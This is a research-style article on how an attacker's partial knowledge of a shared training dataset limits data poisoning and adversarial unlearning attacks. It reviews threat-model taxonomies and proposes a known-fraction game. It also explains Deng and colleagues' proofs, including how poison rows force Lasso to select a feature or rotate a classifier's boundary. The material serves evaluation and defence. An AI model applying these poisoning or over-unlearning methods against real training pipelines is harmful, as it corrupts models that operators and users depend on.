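# Attackers who know part of a training dataset: how the share they know limits poisoning and unlearning attacks

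## Shared training data and what an attacker may know about it

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model misbehaves. A newer kind of attack removes data instead, by abusing the procedures that let people withdraw data they contributed. Both are easier to plan for an attacker who can read the whole dataset, but many cannot. A partially informed adversary has seen some of the training examples but not all. Researchers were slow to study how much partial knowledge limits the damage. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) listed the attacker's knowledge of the clean training set among the less investigated aspects of poisoning.

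This question arises whenever many people contribute training data to one model. iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of plants and animals and help each other name them, uses those photographs to train an image classifier, a program that identifies the species in a picture. According to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, the training set grows by over a million photos every month. The public archives omit about 30% of the photos, which users have chosen not to share, but the models train on all of them, as iNaturalist explained to a user who had asked about downloading a model. An outsider with enough time and storage could therefore collect only about 70% of the training photos.

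Suppose contributors supply 50,000 labelled images in ten categories, a developer trains a classifier on them, and a service provider runs it. One contributor is an attacker who has seen 5,000 of the images (10%), contributes 100 (0.2%) and cannot inspect the model. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used the same proportions in one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

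### Poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates poisoning with street signs. A classifier in effect learns a boundary between images of stop signs and images of speed-limit signs. The attacker adds some images that resemble stop signs but are labelled "speed limit". Training shifts the boundary to fit these images, and the classifier then mistakes genuine stop signs for speed-limit signs.

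That attack makes the classifier less accurate for everyone. Other attackers want the model to misclassify one particular image without affecting the others. A third group plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern to some training images and giving those images a label they choose. The trained model then gives that label to any image with the pattern.

Knowledge of the data comes in when the attacker chooses the poison. Many published attacks treat the choice as two nested optimisation problems. Write D for the clean training data, P for the poison and V for some clean images held back for checking:

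choose P to make the error on V as large as possible, for the model θ\* that has the lowest training error on D and P together.

The inner problem, finding θ\*, is the victim's ordinary training, and the outer problem is the attacker's. The attacker controls only P, but the formula also includes D. An attacker who has not seen D cannot solve the problem as written and has to substitute something else for D.

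### Machine unlearning

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased. Deleting the file may not be enough, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. These examples form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. If the attacker with 100 images in the 50,000-image pool withdraws them all, the forget set has 100 images and the retain set has 49,900. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that unlearning must always be judged against a model trained on the retain set alone.

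Exact unlearning meets that standard completely. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. "Exact" therefore means that the unlearned model comes from the same probability distribution as a retrained one. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch without the withdrawn data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a faster one in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). In the example, the operator would split the 50,000 images into, say, 20 shards of 2,500, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. When somebody withdraws a photograph, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it, using the remaining 2,499 images. On a simple task in 2019, a version of this scheme was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. Yoon and colleagues noted in 2026, however,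 that exact unlearning is still rarely attainable for large models.

Approximate unlearning keeps the trained model and adjusts it, aiming to land close to the retrained one. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples. One simple approximate method takes steps in the opposite direction for the forget set:

new parameters = old parameters + η × (sum of the error gradients over the forget set).

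The gradient of an example is the direction in which the model's error on it rises fastest, and η is the step size. To make the model forget one photograph of a cat, the operator changes the model until it does worse on that photograph. This is quick, but the formula includes only the forget set, so nothing in it preserves what the model learned from everyone else's images. A malicious contributor can exploit this by supplying carefully prepared images, waiting for training to finish, and then requesting their removal, as any contributor has the right to do.

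A model retrained without an example may still classify it correctly. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), who prefer to call this kind of deletion "untraining", describe a dataset with several circles and very few stars. If two circles and a star are removed and the model is retrained, it still recognises the removed circles, because others like them remain, but it no longer recognises the star. The effect of a deletion therefore depends on what other people have contributed, and an attacker who has seen none of their data has no direct way to tell which images are rare.

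### Seeing the data, controlling it, and seeing the model

Descriptions of attackers often conflate how much of the training data the attacker knows, how much the attacker controls, and what access the attacker has to the model. The example keeps these separate. The known fraction, p, is the share of the training examples that the attacker has seen. Here the attacker has seen 5,000 of 50,000, so p is 0.1. The attacker controls 100 of the 50,000, a share of 0.002. (Cinà and colleagues use p for this controlled share, and class anything up to 10% as a small amount of poisoning.) An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internal parameters, while one with black-box access can only send the model inputs and see its outputs.

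Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If the developer leaks the dataset, the known fraction rises to 1, but the attacker still controls 100 images and still cannot read the parameters. If the parameters leak instead, the attacker gains white-box access but has seen no more images than before. The one small link is that attackers know the images they contributed, so an attacker with 100 images in the pool has a known fraction of at least 0.002.

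The usual labels obscure these differences. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a grey-box attacker as one with anything between that and almost no knowledge. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, uses "grey-box" both for an attacker who knows the model's architecture and for one who knows a subset of the training data. The attacker in the 50,000-image pool would be grey-box for NIST but black-box for Cinà and colleagues, whose black-box category includes attackers with partial knowledge of the data. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lists the attack of Ma and colleagues as black-box. That label fits what the attacker knows about the model, but in one version of the attack the attacker has the entire training set.

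Some papers separate what an attacker knows about the model from what they know about the training data. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which concerns attacks on privacy, considers one white-box attacker with a few samples from the same distribution as the training data and another with no training data. If a paper only calls an attack "black-box", readers cannot tell whether the attacker had seen none of the training images or all of them.

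### Why other people's data is worth having

One reason for an attacker to look at the pool is to find its particular weak points. Two pools drawn from the same source differ by chance. If one contains only a dozen white cats, a few well-chosen images could decide how the model treats white cats. An attacker who knows only what such pools look like on average cannot tell which weak points a given pool has. Deng and colleagues compare this ignorance to the secret randomness that cryptography relies on, since an attacker may know the algorithm and the distribution fully and still not know which data were drawn.

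Seeing a tenth of the pool is of limited help in finding which kinds of image the pool lacks. If the 5,000 images are a random sample and the pool contains a dozen white cats, the sample will usually include one or two of them, but more than a quarter of the time it will include none. A kind of image that is missing from the 5,000 may also be common among the other 45,000. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, warn that such an attacker may aim at gaps that the victim's model does not have, and so overestimate the effect of the attack.

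Estimating the distribution of the data is much easier. For any measurable feature of the images, such as brightness, the average over 5,000 randomly chosen images typically differs from the average over all 50,000 by little more than one hundredth of a standard deviation. An attack that needs only averages of this kind might lose little at p = 0.1, while one that depends on particular gaps could lose most of its effectiveness. This calculation assumes a random sample. An attacker whose images come from three friends who all photograph the same garden may get the distribution quite wrong.

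The attacker can also use the data to train a stand-in for the model, which is the usual workaround for not knowing D in the poisoning problem. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) describes how the attacker collects surrogate data to replace the training examples they have not seen, ideally from the same distribution, and uses it to train a surrogate classifier that should resemble the real one. The attacker has full access to this surrogate, so they develop the attack against it and hope that it also works on the real model. Whether it does depends on how similar the two models are, which depends partly on the surrogate data.

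Other users who contributed training images may collude with an attacker and hand those images over, which raises the fraction of the dataset the attacker knows. Ma and colleagues also consider a dishonest developer, who can raise that fraction to 1 because training the model required the whole dataset.

An attacker can use related public data in place of the training data they have not seen, but this does not increase the fraction of the training set they know. Ma and colleagues, for example, use plain handwritten digits to prepare an attack on a model trained on digits with photographic backgrounds.

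Attackers can also learn about a dataset through deletion requests. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for certain tasks, a system that imitates perfect retraining can reveal almost its entire dataset to an attacker who only issues deletion requests. The number of data points the attacker must control can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows. An estimate of what an attacker knows may therefore be correct today but too low after a series of deletions.

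### The attacker who sees everything

Evaluators often just assume that the attacker knows the whole dataset. Deng and colleagues found this assumption, stated or unstated, in many theoretical analyses of poisoning, and it is still used. For example, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the parameter values at every step of training.

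Assuming a fully informed attacker is sensible for a certificate, because a guarantee that holds against the best-informed attacker also holds against anyone who knows less and can do no more. Both NIST and Cinà and colleagues defend white-box analysis as a test of the worst case. The assumption is less suitable for estimating how much harm to expect. Suciu and colleagues argue that overestimating the adversary gives an inaccurate picture of the threat to real applications. Some recent work assumes an attacker who knows much less. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the attacker has no access to the training data and does not know which web pages the developer will collect. Partial attacker knowledge gets less attention, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still lists it as future work.

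This gap matters in practice to anyone who runs a shared pool. Suppose a test gives the attacker all 50,000 images, and the attacker's 100 contributions then reduce the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. If the operator has good reason to think any real attacker has seen only about 5,000 of those images, they need to know how much the test overstates the damage such an attacker could do. The real loss might still be close to 30 points, or it might be nearer to 3.

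## Stating the attacker's knowledge precisely

An evaluator has to repeat the test with a less informed attacker to find out whether the loss is closer to 30 points or to 3, and must first decide exactly what that attacker has seen. Papers on poisoning usually describe what the attacker knows, but many of them share an older vocabulary that has no terms for how much the attacker knows.

### "Perfect" and "limited" knowledge

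In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) studied attacks on feature selection, the step in which a learner decides which features, or measurements of each example, to keep. They listed three things an attacker may know: the training data, the features and the algorithm. An attacker with "perfect knowledge" knows all three. An attacker with "limited knowledge" knows the features and the algorithm but has to collect surrogate data. To attack a malware detector, for instance, they might set up decoy computers and gather whatever malware infects them.

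Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, added the trained model's parameters, which gives a list of four:

attacker's knowledge = (data, features, algorithm, parameters).

They put a hat over any item the attacker can only approximate, and distinguished two kinds of limited knowledge. In a surrogate-data attack, the attacker estimates the model's parameters from other data, so both the data and the parameters get hats. In a surrogate-learner attack, the attacker has the real training data, perhaps because it is public, but trains a different kind of model on it. "Limited knowledge" can therefore describe an attacker who has seen none of the training set or one who has seen all of it.

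In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) kept the four items but called the two cases white-box and black-box. Their black-box attacker knows only the features and cannot even query the model.

The term "limited knowledge" is still ambiguous. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an attacker who knows the whole training set, the features, the model and the objective, but not which defence the victim uses. That is sensible in a paper about evading defences, but a reader who assumed that "limited" referred to the data would put p below 1 when it is exactly 1.

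The hat is not much more precise. It marks the data as approximate but doesn't show how many real training examples the approximation contains. Xiao and colleagues mention that an attacker may have partial access to the training data, but their formal definition of partial knowledge just gives the attacker a surrogate dataset. An attacker with half of the real examples would get the same symbol as one with only similar examples from elsewhere.

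### The four dimensions of FAIL

Suciu and colleagues wanted a finer description. A commercial malware detector, they point out, may combine a published architecture with private data and a mixture of known and secret features, and neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes someone attacking it. Their FAIL model takes its name from four dimensions:

- **Features:** which features the attacker can read.
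- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the victim's.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can modify.

Leverage describes what the attacker controls, while the other three describe what the attacker knows. The model separately limits how many poisoned examples the attacker can add.

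For the instances, Suciu and colleagues ask evaluators whether the attacker knows the entire training set, whether the attacker knows part of it, and whether the known examples are enough to train a robust classifier. The last question is about the number of known examples, which a percentage alone does not give. A tenth of a 50,000-image pool is 5,000 images, enough to train a rough classifier, but a tenth of the 102-patient dataset that Deng and colleagues used in some of their experiments is about ten patients. Anyone who reports p should therefore also report the size of the dataset.

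The dimensions can also depend on one another. If a text classifier's features include rare words taken from the training data, an attacker who has not seen the texts containing those words will not know those features. An evaluator who lowers p but still gives the attacker the complete feature list may be assuming knowledge the attacker could not have.

Suciu and colleagues also used FAIL to check, for each dimension, whether earlier papers stated any limit on the attacker and whether they included tests of the attack under different limits. A reviewer can ask the same questions about p. A paper may describe an attacker with partial knowledge but include tests at only one level of partial knowledge, or no such tests.

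### Percentages and categories

Ma and colleagues do quantify the attacker's knowledge. Their "Dataset Knowledge" is the known fraction p of the whole dataset, written as a percentage. In their experiments on colluding users, they set it to 1%, 5% and 10% for two collections of 60,000 small greyscale images, and to 2%, 5% and 10% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each. The lowest settings correspond to 600 and 1,000 images, respectively. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, that is about ten images per category.

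Some percentages in threat models measure how much of the training data the attacker controls, rather than how much they know. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker has "poisoning access" to a fraction ρ of the training set, picks that many examples at random and replaces them with altered versions. This ρ sets only a minimum for the known fraction p. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists control of training data as a capability and treats knowledge separately, but it gives no percentages for how much of the data grey-box attackers know.

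Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, use categories instead. They consider an attacker who sends deletion requests to make a model worse, and describe this attacker by the number of examples to be deleted, the fraction of examples the attacker may choose from, and what the attacker knows about the model and about the training set. An attacker who does not know the training set is "blind". One who knows it faces a "known training set", and one who can also add examples to it faces a "selected" (elsewhere "chosen") training set.

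This list separates knowledge from the right to request deletions, but its categories of knowledge are coarse. Jasiorski and colleagues apply "known" to an attacker who knows only part of the training set, so the term covers any p above 0. "Selected" describes something the attacker can do, so it would include a contributor who adds 100 images without looking at anyone else's.

### A game with the known fraction as a parameter

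Cryptographers often define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger, who stands for the system under attack. Deng and colleagues defined poisoning this way for attackers who have seen nothing and attackers who have seen everything. Their game needs only one more parameter to cover the cases in between. Write S for the training data, so that D can stand for damage:

1. The challenger draws a dataset S of n examples from some distribution.
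2. The challenger shows the attacker a subset K of S, containing pn examples.
3. The attacker, who also knows the learning algorithm, chooses up to k changes. Depending on the attack, these are examples to add, to alter or to have deleted.
4. The challenger trains one model with the changes and one without them, and compares the two.

The damage D(p) is the average difference over many repetitions, since S, K and the training all involve chance.

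At p = 1, the subset K is all of S, which gives the data-aware game. At p = 0, K is empty, so the attacker learns nothing about S in step 2, and it makes no difference whether the challenger draws S before or after the attacker chooses the changes. This case is therefore equivalent to the data-oblivious game of Deng and colleagues, in which the attacker chooses first. Their data-aware game differs only in that the challenger draws S first and gives it to the attacker. They count the attacker as winning if the model selects different features after poisoning, so the average damage is the probability of winning. They prove that this probability can be much higher in the data-aware game.

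Attacks that misuse deletion need a longer fourth step. The attacker contributes examples, the challenger trains on everything, and the attacker then requests the deletion of those examples. Deleting any data may reduce accuracy, so Ma and colleagues compare the model's accuracy after this deletion with its accuracy after unlearning normal data. The damage in such a game is the difference between the two accuracies, which measures over-unlearning.

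The attack budget k also needs a limit on the size of each change. Deng and colleagues cap the size of every added row because a single extreme poison example could otherwise have an unlimited effect on the model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* distinguishes an attacker who can modify some examples within fixed bounds from one who can replace them with anything. An evaluator who relaxes the size limit while raising p cannot tell which change caused the extra damage.

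### What the known fraction leaves open

Two evaluators can both set p = 0.1 and run different games, because step 2 does not specify how the challenger picks K. Deng and colleagues tested partly informed attackers by showing them a random sample of rows. In Ma and colleagues' scenario, users hand over their data, which suggests whole personal collections, but the paper's definition of Dataset Knowledge fits either kind of sample. Personal collections can leave out whole categories. A random 2% of CIFAR-100 will almost always include all hundred categories. Ten users with 100 images each also hold 2% of a 50,000-image pool, but if all ten photograph only birds, the attacker sees only birds. This matters for attacks like Ma and colleagues', which prepares images for every category. Evaluators should therefore report the number of known examples in each category, or at least whether any category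 is missing.

Whether the attacker's own data count as part of what the attacker knows can also cause confusion. Ma and colleagues count them, since they belong to the training set. The choice hardly matters in the running example, where the attacker has seen 5,000 of 50,000 images (10%), or 4,900 of 49,900 (9.8%) without the attacker's own 100. But if an attacker supplies 5,000 of the 50,000 images and has seen nobody else's, p is 0.1 when its own images are counted and 0 when they are not. The lower figure is more informative, because the attacker learns nothing from its own images about the data they will be mixed with. Papers that test heavy poisoning should give both figures.

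An attacker may also know only part of each example. In FAIL, the known instances come with their labels, but someone who finds a photograph online may not know which label the developer gave it. The same is true in malware detection, where the developer's engineers or an antivirus service often assign the labels. The attacker may also have the raw file without the features that the developer computed from it. An attacker who has 5,000 images without labels knows less than one who has the same images with labels, even though p = 0.1 for both, although the labels are easy to guess for photographs of common animals.

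The largest omission is probably the attacker's knowledge of the distribution. Deng and colleagues give the attacker the distribution in both of their games, and they still count a participant as data-oblivious if it holds other data from the same source. They contrast this with earlier work on "blind" attackers, who do not know even the distribution. All of these attackers have p = 0, but one may own a million matching photographs and another none. An attacker may also know a summary of the training data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe an earlier attack that draws its poison from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution fitted to the clean training data. To prepare it, an attacker would need the average of each feature and the way the features vary together, but no individual rows.

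*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a framework for attackers who cooperate, lists the overlap between the attacker's data and the training data as one factor and the similarity of the two distributions as another. Other descriptions don't separate these two kinds of knowledge. One attacker in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* holds "a small number" of training samples, which could mean ten or a thousand, and the paper specifies only that their distribution matches that of the training data. p is above 0 if these samples come from the training set itself, and 0 if they only resemble it.

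Finally, K can go out of date. Jasiorski and colleagues point out that in a large system an attacker's deletion requests will arrive mixed with those of ordinary users, so some examples the attacker saw may be gone by the time of the attack. The attacker's knowledge can also grow, as in the deletion-request attack of Cohen and colleagues. A game with a single, fixed K fits an attacker who sees the data once and then makes a single attack. For a longer campaign, the evaluator must state when the attacker saw the data and whether the attacker learns anything from the system's responses.

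### From colluding users to a known fraction

Operators are more likely to have a view on how many users might collude than on how many images an attacker has seen. Converting one into the other requires knowing how much each user holds:

p = (examples held by the colluding users) / (examples in the whole pool).

Suppose 500 users each supply 100 of the 50,000 images. When m of N users with equal holdings collude, p = m/N, where m includes the attacker and p includes the attacker's own images. Ten colluders give p = 0.02, and fifty give p = 0.1.

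Contributions to shared projects are often much less even. Suppose instead that ten enthusiasts supply 4,020 images each and the other 490 users supply 20 each. The pool still contains 50,000 images, but the ten enthusiasts hold 80% of them. The known fraction now depends mostly on who colludes:

| Colluding users | p with equal holdings | p with unequal holdings, no enthusiasts | p with unequal holdings, all ten enthusiasts |
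|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.804 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 250 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With ten colluders, p can range from 0.004 to 0.804, a factor of about 200. If the ten are chosen at random from the unequal pool, the average p is 0.02, the same as with equal holdings, but no group of ten has that value. About 82% of groups include no enthusiast and have p = 0.004, while the rest have p of at least 0.084. For an operator who wants to limit what an attacker can learn, the few largest accounts matter more than the number of accounts.

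Colluders may also act on the attacker's behalf. If fifty users hand over their images and each also submits 100 poisoned ones, both p and the budget k rise, with k going from 100 to 5,000. An experiment on the effect of knowledge has to keep k fixed, which means assuming that the colluders only share data.

In the running example, the pool has 50,000 labelled images in ten categories, contributed in equal numbers by 500 users. The attacker and 49 other users, chosen at random, share their images and labels before training, so p = 0.1, counting the attacker's own images. The attacker has no other data from the same source, may contribute 100 images and later withdraw them, and cannot inspect or query the model.

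The word "collusion" has another meaning in Duddu and colleagues' framework, where attackers coordinate so that one attack strengthens another. For example, someone who poisons the training data can make the model memorise more of it, which helps a second attacker who later queries the model to find out whose data it was trained on. Two attackers may also both target the finished model, with one selling the other the model's answers. Neither case requires anyone to hand over training data, so a result about this kind of collusion may have no bearing on p.

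### The recovered share of damage

Once an evaluator has measured the damage at several known fractions, a natural summary is how much of the advantage of full knowledge the partly informed attacker gets. The recovered share of damage is

R(p) = (D(p) − D(0)) / (D(1) − D(0)).

R(p) is 0 if the known examples do not help the attacker and 1 if the attacker does as much damage as one who has seen the whole training set. Suppose the attacker's 100 images lower the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points at p = 1, 12 points at p = 0.1 and 6 points at p = 0. Then R(0.1) is (12 − 6) / (30 − 6), or 0.25. At p = 0.1 the attacker does 40% of the full damage, but could have done half of that without knowing any of the training set.

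The value of R(p) depends on how the zero-knowledge attacker is defined. In Deng and colleagues' simulations with artificial data, the attacker at p = 0 picks a target at random. Another evaluator might give that attacker a surrogate dataset from the same distribution. If this raised D(0) from 6 points to 10, R(0.1) would fall from 0.25 to 0.1, even though the partly informed attacker had done the same damage. The lower figure would mean that seeing 5,000 of the real images added little beyond what similar images from elsewhere could provide. Both baselines are legitimate, but they measure different things, so an evaluator should say which one they used.

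Often nobody has measured D(0). Ma and colleagues tested an attacker with no knowledge of other users' data, but on different datasets from those in their collusion experiments, so the results cannot serve as D(0) for those experiments. Without D(0), we can still calculate D(p)/D(1), which is 0.4 in the example. This ratio is an upper limit on R(p) as long as D(p) is no greater than D(1) and the uninformed attack does not improve the model, because subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it smaller. The damage at the lowest known fraction in the study can supply a lower limit. If that damage was 8 points at p = 0.01, and an attacker who knew nothing would have done no more than that, then R(0.1) is at least (12 − 8) / (30 − 8), or 0.18. Reporting a range of 0.18 to 0.40 is better than treating the missing D(0) as zero.

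Some studies fix the attacker's goal and measure what the attacker needs to reach it. Deng and colleagues, for instance, count how many poison examples it takes to make the model select a feature it would otherwise ignore. The same formula works with these counts in place of D. If the attacker needs 100 examples at p = 0, 60 at p = 0.5 and 20 at p = 1, then R(0.5) is (60 − 100) / (20 − 100), or 0.5. This is a share of the reduction in poison examples, and it may differ from the share of damage that the same attacker would recover with a fixed number of examples.

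R becomes unreliable when full knowledge adds little to the damage. If the damage is 6 points at p = 0 and 8 at p = 1, a one-point error in D(p) changes R by 0.5, and random variation between training runs could easily cause such an error. The raw figures are then more useful. R can also be above 1 or below 0. An ideal attacker never does worse by seeing more, since they can ignore the extra examples, but a particular published method may do worse if K is small or lopsided.

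## Why seeing the actual data can help: the proofs

Deng and colleagues proved in a 2021 NeurIPS paper that reading the dataset can turn an attack that almost never works into one that almost always does, even if the attacker already knows the distribution behind the data. Their main theorem compares a data-oblivious attacker with a data-aware one. The two differ only in that the data-aware attacker has seen the examples drawn from that distribution.

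### How Lasso selects features

Suppose researchers have measured thousands of features of each patient in a study, such as the activity of different genes, and want to find the few that affect how severe a disease becomes. In Deng and colleagues' example of such a task, the attacker is a drug company that wants an irrelevant feature to look important so it can advertise a medicine.

Lasso, a standard method of feature selection, gives every feature a weight and predicts each patient's severity as the weighted sum of that patient's features. With n patients, it uses the weights that minimise

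(1/n) × (sum of squared prediction errors) + (2λ/n) × (sum of the absolute values of the weights).

The second part is a penalty that grows as the weights move away from zero, and λ sets its size. When λ is large, most of the weights in the best solution are exactly zero. Lasso selects the features with nonzero weights.

The model gives a feature a nonzero weight only if the feature correlates strongly enough with the errors that the other features leave. For each patient, the residual is the actual severity minus the predicted one. A feature's score is the sum, over all patients, of the feature's value times the residual. Moving the feature's weight from zero by a tiny amount δ, in the better direction, lowers the sum of squared errors by about 2δ times the absolute value of the score and raises the penalty by 2δλ (leaving out the common factor 1/n). The weight therefore stays at zero as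 long as the score is between −λ and λ. An irrelevant feature has a score of zero on average, but in any given group of patients, some of these features will correlate with the residuals by chance.

To get a feature selected, the attacker adds invented patients who have the value 1 for that feature, 0 for every other feature, and a severity of 1 (or −1 if the feature's score is negative). While the feature's weight is zero, Lasso predicts a severity of zero for these patients, so each of them adds exactly 1 to the size of the score. The number of patients needed is λ minus the size of the current score. If λ is 120, a feature with a score of 80 takes 40 patients, and one with a score of 5 takes 115.

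Deng and colleagues describe this attack as almost optimal for adding a chosen feature. It uses only the sign of the score from the training data, but the attacker also needs the data to choose the feature.

### A weak point that only the sample reveals

The proof uses two definitions. A dataset is k-unstable on a feature if Lasso leaves that feature out but would select it if some k rows were added. A distribution is resilient if any k poison rows fixed in advance have at most a small probability of changing which features Lasso selects.

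A distribution can be resilient even though nearly every dataset drawn from it has an unstable feature. Suppose, for example, that there are 5,000 irrelevant features, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unstable in a given dataset, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is unstable is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. An attacker who reads the data can find an unstable feature and use all k rows on it, while an attacker who has to choose a feature beforehand succeeds 0.1% of the time.

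In general, if a dataset has an unstable feature with probability b, a data-aware attacker can win with probability at least b by looking for it. A data-oblivious attacker must choose the poison before the challenger draws the data, so resilience limits its chance of winning. Choosing the poison at random doesn't help, because a random choice can do no better on average than the best fixed one.

Deng and colleagues then had to find a distribution with both properties, and they used one with independent Gaussian features. Their theorem states that for any number of poison rows k and any two probabilities a < b, such as 1% and 99%, there are a dataset size, a number of features, a spread of the data and a set of true weights for which:

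- Lasso finds the correct features in the clean data with high probability.
- Every data-oblivious attacker with k rows changes the selected features with probability at most a.
- Some data-aware attacker with k rows changes them with probability at least b.

The number of features does most of the work. The chance that one particular feature is unstable doesn't depend on how many others there are, so adding features makes it nearly certain that some feature is. The blind attacker gains nothing from this. Deng and colleagues bound the blind attacker's probability of success by

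2 × exp(−(λ − 2k)² / (2(n + k)σ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the feature values, and the number of features does not appear in the formula at all. The 2k is there because a poison row's residual can be as large as 2, so k rows can move a score by at most 2k.

Deng and colleagues show that a blind attacker has a better chance of success by concentrating the poison on one feature than by spreading it over several. Very high scores are so rare in a Gaussian distribution that pushing two features half as far each is less likely to succeed than pushing one feature the whole way.

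The gap also exists only when the dataset is small relative to the attack. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier result by Thakurta and Smith that Lasso keeps the correct features, whatever the attacker knows, if the number of clean rows grows faster than the square of the number of poison rows and is large enough for the number of features. Both attackers then fail, so seeing the data doesn't help.

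### Between none of the data and all of it

The theorem covers only p = 0 and p = 1, but it also has a consequence for attackers in between. Deng and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the examples one at a time, and has to decide about each before seeing the next, must be stronger than a blind attacker, weaker than a data-aware one, or both. Otherwise all three would be equally strong, which the theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who knows any fraction of the data between 0 and 1. The damage must therefore rise somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1, but the reasoning doesn't show where.

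A simplified model, which is not part of Deng and colleagues' paper, gives a rough idea of the shape. Take 300 rows and 500,000 irrelevant features, the sizes they used in a simulation. Assume that the features are independent and that the feature values and residuals all have a standard deviation of 1. A score is then a sum of 300 random terms, with a standard deviation of √300, or about 17.3. Suppose the attacker sees a random fraction p of the rows, picks the feature with the highest score on those rows, and pushes that score upwards. Measured in standard deviations,

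full score = √p × (score on the known rows) + √(1 − p) × (score on the unseen rows).

The correlation between the score on the known rows and the full score is therefore √p. The highest of 500,000 independent standard Gaussian scores is about 4.7 on average. The feature the attacker picks still has an expected score of zero on the unseen rows, so its expected full score is √p × 4.7. That is about 2.1 for an attacker who has seen 20% of the rows and about 3.3 for one who has seen half.

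With λ = 120, these scores translate into the following numbers of poison rows:

| Known fraction p | Expected full score, in standard deviations | Average number of poison rows needed | Share of the saving recovered | Chance that 51 poison rows are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 0% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 94 | 32% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 83 | 45% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 62 | 71% | 19% |
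| 0.8 | 4.2 | 47 | 89% | 68% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 38 | 100% | almost 100% |

If an evaluator counts poison rows, the recovered share R(p) is √p, and the first few known examples help the attacker most. If the evaluator instead fixes the budget at 51 rows and measures how often the attack works, R(0.5) is about 0.19, and most of the benefit comes when the attacker knows a large fraction of the dataset. Knowing half the dataset therefore gives about 71% of the advantage of full knowledge by the first measure and about 19% by the second, so a paper that reports a recovered share should state which quantity it measured.

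The model somewhat overstates what a partly informed attacker can do, because in practice the attacker would also have to estimate the residuals from the known rows. It understates what a blind attacker can do, because it makes every feature equally likely to be weak. In real data, some irrelevant features may come close to being selected in almost every sample. A blind attacker who knows the distribution can find these by simulating many datasets and noting which features are most often unstable, as Deng and colleagues suggest. The advantage of seeing the actual data therefore shrinks as the weak points become more predictable.

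### Moving a classifier's boundary

Deng and colleagues also proved a separation for classification, where the attacker wants the model to make more mistakes. The examples are points in a plane, drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin. A point's label depends on which side of a line through the origin it is on. The learner chooses the line that misclassifies the fewest training points. The attacker may add εn points to a dataset of n.

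A data-aware attacker trains a line on the clean data, then rotates it until it misclassifies one training point fewer than the εn poison points available. The attacker places all the poison between the two lines, right next to the rotated one, with labels that only the rotated line gets right. The original line now makes εn mistakes and the rotated line makes εn − 1, so the learner picks the rotated line. The written proof instead puts the poison on the original line, where a tiny rotation would fit it, but the accompanying experiment puts it at the rotated line, as the argument requires. With 50,000 training points and ε = 0.01, the attacker has 500 poison points and can rotate the line by about 1.8 degrees, which makes it misclassify about 1% of new points. In general, the added error is of order ε.

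A data-oblivious attacker must place the poison without knowing where the true line is, and every direction is equally likely. Poison far from the line has no effect, because the learner would have to misclassify too many clean points to fit it. If the attacker puts all 500 poison points in one place, the line passes within 1.8 degrees of them about 2% of the time, and then the added error is at most about 1%. The average added error is therefore at most 0.02%, or 2ε². For large datasets, Deng and colleagues prove a limit of order ε² for every data-oblivious attacker.

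This theorem is weaker evidence than the Lasso theorem for the value of seeing the training set, because its blind attacker doesn't know the distribution either. The challenger picks the line at random and keeps it secret. An attacker who knew the line could put the 500 points about 1.6 degrees away from it without seeing any training data. The wedge would contain about 440 clean points, give or take a few dozen, so the learner would almost always move the line, and the attacker would do nearly as much damage as one who saw the data.

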